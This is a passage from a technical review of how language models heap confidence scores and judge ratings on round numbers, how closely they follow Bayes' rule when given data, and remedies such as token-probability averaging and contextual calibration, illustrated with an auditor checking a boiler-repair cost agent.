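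The comparison with the shortest scale is less fair. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 is above the 90% cut-off, so a model that would have answered 95 out of 100 must give either a 5, which means complete certainty, or a 4, which counts as low.

An auditor can test whether a model tends to produce round numerals by asking for its confidence on an unusual scale, such as 0 to 73. On that scale, confidence of 90%, 95% and 100% becomes 66, 69 and 73. A model that converts its confidence exactly will give few multiples of 5, while one that tends to produce round numerals will answer 65 or 70. The auditor changes one sentence of the prompt, reuses the same questions and needs no access to the model's internals or training data. If 75% of the answers are multiples of 5, 200 questions are enough to measure that share to within about 6 percentage points.

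All six models kept their preference for multiples of 5. These made up 71.2% to 82.6% of ratings on the 0–73 scale and 58.3% to 68.4% on a 3–38 scale, while an even spread would give about 20% on either scale. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell from 1.84 on the standard scale to 1.71 on 0–73 and 1.45 on 3–38.

Rounding 69 to 70 changes the stated confidence by only 1.4 percentage points, and a person rating something out of 73 might well do the same. Rounding could also explain some of the 8.6% to 21.2% of ratings that fell outside the range on the 3–38 scale, because Dai and Wang counted anything more than 1.75 points outside, which includes a 38 rounded up to 40. The test shows that models still prefer round numerals when the scale changes, but not whether the preference comes from corpus frequency, as Dai and Wang suspect, or from a learned rounding rule.

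Unusual scoring ranges can distort results when software converts the scores back to a standard scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied LLM judges, which are models that score other models' answers. They changed only the range and kept the answers and criteria fixed. On a range from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of them. A 7.0 on that range converts to 80 out of 100, so many answers lost 20 points. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often gave 2.0, which did little harm because 2.0 is close to the top.

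Part of this effect comes from unclear instructions. When Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer, the share of maths scores that differed from the 0–5 scores by more than 10 points (after conversion) fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Dai and Wang's prompts already explained both ends of the scale, so unclear instructions are less likely to explain the heaping they found.

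### Essay grades and judges' favourite scores

*CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) is an early report of heaped grades. A model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, and its grades clustered on multiples of 5, with 65 the most common. The paper reports that 65 was also the most common grade in all its other grading experiments, across different datasets. That suggests a bias towards the number itself, but the paper doesn't compare the grades with teachers' grades, which may well be round too.

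Later studies found that the favourite score depends on the model. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 out of 5, GPT-4o favoured 4, and Mistral Small gave 4 more often than human graders did. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), GPT-OSS judges used much of a 1–10 scale to score solutions to research-level maths problems, while Qwen3 judges' scores clustered near 10.

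Judges seem to favour positions on the scale more than particular digits. When Li and colleagues replaced the scores 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals, most judges' overall distributions changed little. But individual scores were less stable. Nearly one in five of GPT-4o's scores changed with letter grades, even at temperature 0.

A judge model's written reasons can hide the problem. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays from the Thai bar exam in half-point steps. All 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5, although it wrote a coherent legal analysis each time. The analyses alone would not have revealed that the model was using the scale almost as pass/fail.

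Other models avoid the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested this with clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment. Human raters had scored each drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected about 100 drawings at each score, so a grader who agreed with the humans would use all six scores about equally often.

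GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that the humans scored 0. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings they scored 5, and a 4 to another 60. This pattern is not visible in a common summary measure, the share of scores within one point of the human score. That share was 92% for GPT-5, about the same as for a vision model trained on such drawings.

Even a grader with no preference for middle scores will make some errors towards the centre, because a drawing that deserves a 0 can't be scored too low. The trained vision model is a useful control for this. It made such errors on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, so GPT-5's excess is real but moderate.

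The errors at the two ends of the scale probably have different causes. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only 2 that deserved a 1, so it could evidently distinguish the two groups but gave too few 0s. It gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. The simpler explanation may be that GPT-5 could not distinguish the 4s from the 5s as the human raters did, in which case shifting its scores upwards would not help. Zhang and colleagues instead take this as a sign that GPT-5 can give a 5 but tends not to.

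Thirty scored example drawings raised the share of 5s that GPT-5 scored correctly from 22% to 52%, but raised the share of 0s scored correctly only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical wording from the prompt lowered the share of 5s scored correctly to 5%, so caution about medical judgements doesn't seem to cause the errors.

None of these studies measured how much a grade changes when only the quality of the work differs. An auditor could measure this by adding errors to the same essay one at a time and recording the grade after each.

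### What a heap costs

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 answers and time to check 700, so the 300 with the highest confidence should pass unchecked. The model rated 120 answers above 95 and 420 at exactly 95, about the same share as GPT-5.2. No threshold passes exactly 300 answers, because excluding the 95s passes 120 and including them passes 540.

The reviewer has to choose 180 of the 420 tied answers in some other way. If 85% of the 420 are right, a random choice of 180 will include about 27 wrong answers. If a finer rating could select 180 answers of which 95% were right, only 9 would be wrong.

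If a share A of cases scores above the heap and a share T is in it, no threshold can pass a share strictly between A and A + T, because all cases in the heap have the same score. The heap does not prevent the reviewer from passing other shares. For example, if 300 answers had ratings above 95, the reviewer could pass exactly those.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, measured this drawback using 872 film reviews, which Qwen3-32B labelled as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. If the operator sent the least confident 23.6% of reviews to a person, the model's labels for the rest were 97.9% accurate. To reach at least 98%, the operator had to send 39.7%, about 140 more reviews, because the score had no threshold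 in between. With a version of the score calculated from token probabilities, the operator had to send only 28.1% to reach the same target.

The problem affects more than one model. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on yes-or-no questions, in 25 combinations of model and dataset. The median combination had six distinct confidence levels, and 58% of its cases shared the most common one.

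When Sun and colleagues asked for more decimals in confidence scores, to three places, the ranking of cases got worse in all six combinations they tried. For GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, their ranking measure fell from 0.936 to 0.580, below the score of about 0.62 that random scores would get.

Ties matter even more when a judge has to choose between two answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each answer in a pair from 1 to 5 and measured how often the preferred answer got the higher score. It did so in 50.1% of pairs with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge and 16.9% with InternLM2.5 20B, partly because many pairs tied near the top of the scale.

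### Ranking with heaped scores

Heaped scores can still rank cases usefully. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Confidence scores can separate right answers from wrong ones well even if the model uses only two values. Suppose a model always reports 60 or 90, and gives 90 to 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If we pair each right answer with each wrong one, the right answer has the higher score in 64% of pairs and the scores tie in another 32%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80. Two values may be enough for a manager who only wants to divide estimates into "check" and "don't check".

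Reported AUROCs range from modest to good. Merdjanovska and colleagues found averages of 0.66 for Qwen3-32B and 0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kim and colleagues found values from 0.70 to 0.93 for their judges on science and maths questions, and Dai and Wang reported 0.74 to 0.88.

However, at least two of Dai and Wang's AUROC figures can't be right. In their data, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the maximum rating to about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. Even if its other ratings separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed about 0.57, or 0.62 if averaged over the three datasets, but they report 0.79. The 0.74 they report for Qwen3-30B is also higher than its ratings allow. These errors are also a reason to be cautious about their meta-d′ comparisons. The heaping itself is much better established, because Merdjanovska and colleagues and Sun and colleagues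 found it independently.

Some other ranking measures overrate confidence scores that cluster on a few values. Sun and colleagues conclude that confidence ratings rank cases surprisingly well, with an average of 0.80 on a measure where 0 should mean random order and 1 perfect order. But GPT-5-nano still got 0.50, even though it gave every case the same confidence level and so could not rank them. Its results match what a program produces when it draws a straight line between the few available thresholds, as if an operator could stop partway through a group of cases with the same score. Merdjanovska and colleagues warn against this interpolation. When they replaced the straight lines with steps in a related measure, one of the five methods they compared fell from first place to last.

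A good ranking also doesn't make the numbers meaningful. Kim and colleagues' smallest Gemma judge had an AUROC of 0.875, yet 88% of its converted scores moved by more than 10 points when the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48. A pass mark chosen on one scale would be useless on the other. The manager who wants to check the agent's least certain estimates should therefore set the threshold using past estimates whose actual costs are known, scored on the same scale and with the same prompt. The threshold should be set again whenever the scale or prompt changes.

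## How far models follow data they are given

To judge whether an agent's slope on its invoices is too high or too low, the auditor needs to know how a sensible estimator would weight the invoices against its prior. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining a prior with evidence, gives the exact weights for a coin of unknown bias.

### Updating with a coin

Suppose someone expects a coin to land heads a share m of the time, and holds this view as firmly as if they had already seen s flips. After some new flips, their estimate should be:

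estimate = (s × m + heads) ÷ (s + flips)

Here s is the strength of the prior, not the slope from the earlier equation. The formula treats the prior as s imaginary flips and pools them with the real ones. If m is 0.7 and s is 20, the prior counts as 14 heads in 20 flips. After 3 heads in 10 real flips, the estimate is 17 ÷ 30, or 0.57. After 30 heads in 100, it is 44 ÷ 120, or 0.37. The real flips are 30% heads both times, but the prior has two-thirds of the weight after 10 real flips and one-sixth after 100.

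An auditor can run the formula backwards to measure a model's prior in units of observations. The value of m is the model's answer before it sees any flips, and then:

s = (heads − flips × answer) ÷ (answer − m)

A model that starts at 0.7 and answers 0.5 after 3 heads in 10 flips has an s of 10. If it also answers 0.5 after 30 heads in 100, its s is 100, so no single prior explains both answers. This model answers halfway between its prior and the observed frequency, however much data there is. The auditor should therefore fit one s to answers from sequences of many lengths and check the fit. Using many answers also reduces the effect of rounding. The correct answer of 0.567 in the first example gives an s of 20, but a model that rounds it to 0.55 or 0.60 would seem to have an s of 17 or 30.

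The slope on the average of n invoices should similarly be n ÷ (s + n), where s is the prior's weight measured in invoices. An agent with a slope of 0.6 on the average of forty invoices gives its prior the weight of about 27 invoices.

### What models do with coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models, including Gemma-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly instead of counting replies. Before being shown any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. When told how often the coin landed heads, the base models generally kept the probability of heads between 60% and 80%, whatever share was stated. The tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated share was 0% or 100%.

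Examples had more effect than statements. When the prompt listed past flips, the models' probabilities moved towards the observed share, and as few as three flips made a clear difference. Even with 100 flips, the probabilities did not fully match that share. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are broadly Bayesian and that most of the error comes from poor priors.

That conclusion depends on an extra parameter. The researchers tested updating with sequences of 100 flips from a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. The plain formula did not fit the models' answers, so the researchers multiplied the weight of the prior and all earlier flips by a discount γ at each new flip. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models.

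After many flips, the newest one has a weight of 1 − γ in the estimate. For the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, γ was 0.47, so the latest flip had about 53% of the weight. After 50 flips of an unchanging coin, the latest should have only about 2%. Some discounting of older flips is sensible if the coin can change, but a γ of 0.47 gives an effective memory of about two flips.

An agent with such a short memory would rely mostly on the last few invoices in its folder. The auditor can check this by shuffling the forty invoices. Their average stays the same, so the estimate should too. Gupta and colleagues found that attention, the internal weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text, did not predict how good the model's estimates were, so looking inside the model is not a good substitute for this test.

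In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found larger departures from Bayes' rule. They tested seven tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, usually revealing one flip per message. They compared the answers with the formula for m = 0.5 and s = 2, which treats every possible bias as equally likely at the start. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates often moved towards 0% or 100% when the correct estimate was far from either. Samanta and colleagues call the earlier agreement with Bayes' rule "highly circumstantial".

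Part of the error came from how the flips were divided among messages. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average error was 26.4 percentage points with one flip per message, 15.3 with ten per message, and 18.2 with all 100 in a single message.

The form of the question may also partly explain the larger models' overconfidence. The models had to predict the next flip by replying A or B. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction for every flip is heads. A model that gives heads a probability of 95% may therefore be answering well rather than overestimating the coin's bias. Gupta and colleagues' models were continuing a list of flips, where matching the observed share is the right behaviour. Asking the larger models what percentage of flips will be heads would help distinguish the two explanations.

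The same doubt applies to a second BayesBench task. Models saw a user's ratings of 50 films, identified which of four types of viewer the user was, and predicted one more rating. The largest Llama model was closer than the smallest to the Bayesian answer for the type of viewer (a total variation distance of 0.45, compared with 0.61) but further from it for the rating (0.53, compared with 0.28). Samanta and colleagues take this as evidence that models can infer something without using it properly. But a model that puts nearly all its probability on the most likely rating would also be far from the Bayesian answer.

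### Overreaction in laboratory decisions

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 chose experiments over ten rounds, looking for the best chemical reaction, protein or material. One task had 1,728 possible reactions, and the model could test only 50 of them, five at a time.

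There was no known correct estimate after each round, so the researchers tested whether each model's beliefs were consistent over time. GPT-5-mini read the models' written reasoning and estimated how likely each model thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose.

People who update correctly can't predict the direction of their next change of mind, because they would already have made any change they could foresee. It follows that, on average, their beliefs move only as much as their uncertainty falls:

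excess movement = average movement − average reduction in uncertainty

When there are two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the movement in a step is 2 × (change in p)² and the uncertainty is 2p(1 − p). If p goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the movement is 0.18 and the uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.32. If p then returns to 0.5, the movement grows by another 0.18 and the uncertainty rises back to 0.50. The total movement is then 0.36 with no net reduction in uncertainty, which is an excess of 0.36. A model whose beliefs often swing back and forth like this is overreacting to new data.

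All five models overreacted on all six datasets in this analysis. The researchers left out a seventh because beliefs about its metal mixtures were too hard to read. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. The models overreacted even when the prompt disguised the chemistry as an abstract puzzle about cars, animals and trees.

Errors in reading the beliefs could produce the same pattern, because a reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. After Akke and colleagues corrected for this, a simulated perfect reasoner scored close to zero. The correction assumes that reading errors in different rounds are unrelated, which may not be true when GPT-5-mini reads ten similar texts in a row.

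### Why the coin and laboratory results differ

| Study | How the researchers read the estimate | What they compared it with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gupta and colleagues | Probability of the next word in a list of flips | Bayes' rule with a discount fitted to each model | Often a close fit, but sometimes with a very short memory |
| Samanta and colleagues | Probability of A or B as a prediction | Bayes' rule with a fixed, even prior | Small models moved too little, larger ones often too far |
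| Akke and colleagues | Written reasoning and chosen experiments | The model's own earlier beliefs | Overreaction |

The results conflict less than they seem to. A model that gives the latest flip 53% of the weight would also fail the test for excess movement, because its estimate would swing with almost every flip. Gupta and colleagues describe such a model as Bayesian with a discount, but the discount would count as an error in the other two comparisons.

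The tasks also differ in how much the model already knows and how informative the data are. Akke and colleagues cite earlier work in which models kept their initial views when they reasoned repeatedly about real-world forecasts or academic papers without receiving new data. In card-drawing games, where background knowledge didn't help, models overreacted to weak evidence. In the laboratory tasks, models had useful background knowledge and a few noisy results, and they mostly overreacted.

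The boiler agent also has background knowledge, but it receives forty invoices at once and mainly needs to average them. None of these tasks is similar enough to the boiler agent's to predict whether the agent will move too little or too much, so the auditor has to measure its s directly.

### What a model's prior is worth

Whether a measured s is too high or too low depends on how accurate the prior is. If the model's estimate without invoices is typically as accurate as the average of five invoices, it should count as much as five invoices. With forty invoices in the folder, its weight should be 5 ÷ 45, or about 11%.

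*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on 178 questions, created by filtering three large datasets with randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol. The exact answers are unlikely to appear in training text, but a model with good general knowledge should get close. Each model gave a probability distribution instead of a single number. The researchers compared the distribution's mean with an estimate from a few randomly drawn records, such as five patients or five job adverts.

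The table shows how often the estimate of OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the estimate from the records.

| Topic | 5 records | 10 records | 20 records | 30 records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs and salaries | 37.0% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| Company finance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Health | 74.3% | 59.5% | 47.3% | 37.8% |

Renda and colleagues summarise the models' priors as worth about five records, but the value varies widely by domain. Judged by the number of records at which the win rate is 50%, o4-mini's prior was worth fewer than five records for jobs and between 10 and 20 for health. For company finance, the win rate hardly changed with the number of records, probably because a few huge companies dominate the averages and a small sample often misses them. An auditor therefore can't assume that a value measured in one domain applies to another.

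Even a weak prior can be useful alongside data. When software used Bayes' rule to combine o4-mini's distribution with five records, the combined estimate was more accurate than the five records alone in about 70% of cases in each of the three domains. With 30 records, it was more accurate in 70.5% of cases for jobs, 81.6% for company finance and 50.4% for health. These rates count small and large improvements equally, so they don't show how much accuracy the prior added, or how well o4-mini would have combined the two itself.

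In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) put 400 similar questions about personality, health and jobs to 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. More capable models were generally more accurate. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 91% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

More reasoning did not consistently help, which agrees with OpenEstimate. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium, then only to 37.3% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's hardly changed. DeepSeek-Reasoner seemed to do best at low effort, with an error of 5.9%, but it used up its token allowance on reasoning and left 88.8% of the questions unanswered.

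Some of the priors were consistently too low. On questions about how common health conditions and habits are in the US, the median answer was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Extra information did not reliably correct such errors. In a small trial, access to web search raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. It roughly halved GPT-5.2's error, but that difference could be due to chance.

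### Intervals that are too narrow

Hobor and colleagues also asked the models for a 95% interval around each estimate, which should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it only 9% to 44% of the time.

If software uses a model's intervals to combine its prior with data, intervals that are too narrow give the prior too much weight. The implied s grows with the square of the factor by which the interval is too narrow. Suppose the prior should have an s of 5, but the model's interval is only a quarter as wide as it should be. The software will count the prior as 80 invoices, and forty real invoices will get a third of the weight instead of 89%.

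Conformal prediction is a method of correcting intervals with the help of past cases whose answers are known. In the version that Hobor and colleagues used, the steps for boiler repairs would be:

1. Collect the agent's estimates and intervals for past repairs.
2. Divide each estimate's error by the width of its interval.
3. Sort the n results from smallest to largest. Take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
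4. For a new repair, make the interval run from q widths below the estimate to q widths above it.

If the agent answers $500 with an interval of $450 to $550, the width is $100. A q of 2 gives a new interval of $300 to $700, which is four times as wide. Hobor and colleagues found that q was typically between 2 and 5 and say that intervals must become two to five times as wide, but their formula makes them four to ten times as wide.

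The recommended minimum of 15 past cases is also too low, because step 3 would then require a sixteenth result. A 95% interval needs at least 19 cases. Even with 30, q is the largest result, so one very bad estimate can make every future interval extremely wide.

The correction gives the right coverage only if new repairs resemble past ones, and it doesn't change the estimates. An agent that always answers $500 could have valid 95% intervals, but they would have to be wide enough to include the cost of nearly every boiler repair.

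### Recovering a prior from a chain of answers

The simplest way to find a model's prior is to ask for an estimate without giving any evidence, but the model may refuse or answer differently than it would with evidence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) proposed an indirect method in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. They then drew a new current age at random between 1 and that prediction, asked again in a new prompt, and repeated this for 12 steps in each of 100 chains.

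Each answer combines the model's prior with the age in the prompt. Over many steps, the influence of the starting age fades. If the model samples each answer from the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, the answers eventually follow its prior. This process is mathematically the same as Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution that is hard to calculate directly.

For coins, each prompt showed ten flips and asked how many of the next 100 would be heads. The answer set the probability of heads used to generate the ten flips in the next prompt. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, and Zhu and Griffiths note that people's answers in similar experiments also end near these extremes.

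A model that only repeated the observed share of heads would also produce this pattern. Eventually, ten flips would all come up the same, and the chain would then stay at 0% or 100%. Such a model has an s of 0 in the formula, so the chains are consistent with a very weak prior. They do not show that GPT-4 expects most coins to be two-headed or two-tailed.

The method also depends on the model drawing its answers at random. If the model nearly always returns the same answer, as many tuned models did in the random-number tests, the chain's results may not match the prior, though they can still reveal a strong pull towards one number. An auditor could show the agent two invoices, draw two new amounts around its answer, and repeat with those amounts. If chains starting at $200 and $1,200 both settle near $500, the agent's prior is pulling them there.

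### Evidence that is worth nothing

All these measures assume that the data should carry some weight. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested a case where they should carry none. The study asked 12 models whether a price, such as Bitcoin's, would be higher on a set date a few weeks later, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give a probability, search the web or decline on the grounds that nobody can know.

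In the main comparison, the models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel of market data and 37.6% with a fuller one. They answered 38.3% of the time when the fuller panel had the right format but its technical indicators came from the wrong date, and 36.8% when every figure in it was false. The extra answers therefore did not depend on the figures being true. The models had no way to detect the false figures, so this was not a test of whether they would notice them.

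The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the real one and 70.8% with the false indicators. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed the same pattern. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 nearly always answered, whichever panel they were given. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B responded only weakly. DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.7-plus never answered, although most of Qwen's replies were unreadable.

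Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment, even one close to 50%. This makes the effect look more serious than it is, because 52% is a fairly accurate estimate when both outcomes are equally likely. In a related experiment with 40 cases, the share of responses that gave an answer rose from 6.5% with no data to 54.0% with a full panel. But only 7.5% of responses with the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%.

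The answers were still slightly worse than saying 50% every time. The models tended to expect recent price movements to continue, but in these cases the movements often reversed. That part of the result could be bad luck, since there were only 40 cases and the models mostly agreed with each other.

The models could identify the problem when prompted to check for it. When told to decide first whether the question was answerable, they labelled it unknowable 90% of the time with the full panel, and almost never answered it after doing so. They also declined or searched nearly every time when the panel visibly belonged to a different asset. They struggled when the data looked relevant but was not enough to answer the question.

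An auditor who only changes the invoice amounts would miss this fault, because an agent that follows every number it is given will also have a slope close to 1. The test needs a second version with the same forty amounts on invoices for unrelated work, such as window cleaning. The slope should be close to 1 for the boiler invoices and close to 0 for the unrelated ones.

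## Reducing the bias and checking that the fix worked

The developer should measure the slope before choosing a remedy. If the agent averages the invoices correctly and then rounds, at most its last step needs to change, but if it ignores the invoices, it needs a new way of producing the number.

### Telling the model not to round

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 variations on a plain forecasting prompt. They gave four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training data ended. One variation told the models to make sure their predictions "do not unnecessarily favour round numbers".

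The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The instruction against round numbers raised the score by 0.011 in the main analysis and by 0.007 in a simpler one, so there is no sign that it helped. Neither increase was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of prompts they tried.

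There was also very little to gain. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is:

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

Rounding affects only the second term. Rounding a perfect forecast to the nearest 5 percentage points adds about 0.0002 (0.05² ÷ 12) on average. The standard error in the main analysis was about 0.005, 25 times as large, so the study could not have detected the benefit of removing such rounding.

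Instructions about how to reason did no better. Telling the models not to let initial values influence them changed the score by only 0.001. Telling them to start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule made it worse by 0.030, one of only two significant effects in the main analysis. Asking the models how often similar events had happened in the past seemed to help a little, but only in the simpler analysis. A second experiment, which combined the more promising prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, again found no reliable improvement.

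Newer models may follow such instructions better, and trying one takes almost no effort. Adding one makes the most sense when the agent already uses the invoices and another program needs the unrounded figure.

### Averaging over the token probabilities

Suppose a model grading an essay gives 70, 75 and 80 probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Greedy decoding returns the most probable grade (the mode), which is 70. The mean uses all three:

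0.40 × 70 + 0.35 × 75 + 0.25 × 80 = 74.25

A second essay with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 also has a mode of 70, but its mean is 74.5, so using the mean separates two essays that would tie under the mode.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of answers for which people had picked the better one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judge models. When the judge scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9 without writing out its reasoning, the mean raised accuracy on the larger dataset from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

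Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's modes tied in 17% of pairs, and the researchers counted each tie as half right. Comparing the means identified the better answer in 72% of those pairs. That adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. The probabilities behind a heaped score evidently contained information about which answer was better.

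When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, the spread of its score distribution fell by more than half, and the gain from using the mean shrank to 2.3 points. Once a model has argued for a 7, it puts most of its probability on 7, so taking the mean changes little.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined averaging with a finer scale. The judge scores an answer out of 100, and a program averages over the possible scores and converts the result to the original five-point scale. The paper measured how often a judge's separate scores for two answers conflicted with its choice when it saw both together. With Llama-3.1-70B, averaging on the five-point scale alone lowered the conflict rate from 23.32% to 17.08%, and adding the finer scale lowered it to 14.89%.

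The conflict rate is a weak test of accuracy, though, because it counts tied scores as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one answer in the direct comparison. Breaking the ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts without adding any information. On the five-point scale, the new method was closer to the human-checked score than ordinary scoring was in only 51.77% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B and 50.31% for GPT-4o, which is close to chance.

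Developers who copy the method should also check the formula, because the printed version exponentiates the probabilities before using them to average the scores. If a judge were certain of a score of 90 out of 100, the formula would return about 51. Weighting each score by its probability, divided by the total probability of all valid scores, gives the correct mean.

Longer numbers need a calculation for each digit. For two-digit confidence scores, Merdjanovska and colleagues used:

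confidence = 10 × (average tens digit) + (average units digit)

With Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, this lowered the share of ratings on the five most common values from 92% to 1%. The ratings also became slightly more useful for deciding which answers to keep. Accuracy, averaged over every possible share of rejected answers, rose from 0.713 to 0.736. But the model was as overconfident as before, and its expected calibration error hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234.

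The method requires no extra model call. Predicting a label and a rating costs 1.7 times as much as predicting the label alone. Averaging four sampled ratings worked about equally well but costs 6.8 times as much as predicting the label alone. Sampling is the fallback when a closed model's provider does not return token probabilities.

The digit formula can give the wrong mean when the likely numbers have different tens digits. If a model is equally likely to write 69 or 70, the true mean is 69.5. The average tens digit is 6.5, which contributes 65, but the software has units probabilities only for the tens digit the model wrote. The formula therefore adds 0 and gives 65 if the model wrote 7, or adds 9 and gives 74 if it wrote 6. For an open model, scoring every complete number avoids this error.

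Averaging also can't supply evidence that the model never used. If the boiler agent gives $500 a probability of 0.9 and $480 a probability of 0.1 whatever the invoices contain, its mean is always $498. Averaging lowers Whipple's index from 500 to 0, but the estimates are just as useless. And a mean can be a price that nobody charges. If a repair costs either $200 for a valve or $1,000 for a pump, equal probabilities give a mean of $600, which may be a sensible amount to budget across many repairs but is a poor prediction of the next bill.

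### Dividing out the model's preference

If a model favours a number before it sees any evidence, a program can measure that preference on a blank prompt and divide it out. Suppose a model chooses between 50 and 47:

| Answer | Probability with evidence | Probability on a blank prompt | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 47 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |

The evidence made 47 six times as likely and 50 only slightly more likely, so the corrected choice is 47.

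Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) called this idea contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave GPT-3 two labelled film reviews, then "N/A" in place of a third, and the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" raises the threshold for calling a real review positive from 50% to 61.8%. The method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. For example, the largest GPT-3 went from 43.9% to 73.9% on sorting news stories into topics without any worked examples.

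Part of the bias removed from GPT-3 resembled a corpus frequency prior. On a dataset with equal numbers of each category, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and the frequency of a category's name in published text correlated at 0.67 with how often the model predicted it.

Equal categories also made the correction safe, because forcing the blank answer to be uniform assumes that every answer is equally likely before the evidence arrives. When that assumption is wrong, the correction removes the base rate. In the earlier medical problem with a 1% base rate, a model that reasoned correctly would answer 1% on the blank prompt and 8.33% after a positive test. Dividing the probabilities after the test by those on the blank prompt gives ratios of 8.33 for "ill" and 0.93 for "healthy". Rescaling these to sum to 1 turns a correct 8.33% into 90%.

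A developer who knows the reference distribution can put the useful part of the prior back:

corrected weight = P(answer with evidence) × (answer's share in the reference) ÷ P(answer on a blank prompt)

If 50 is eight times as common as 47 in past records, the weights are 1.25 × 8 = 10 for 50 and 6 × 1 = 6 for 47, so 50 remains the best answer. The model's preference on a blank input was also eight to one, so in this case it matched the actual frequencies and the correction doesn't change the answer.

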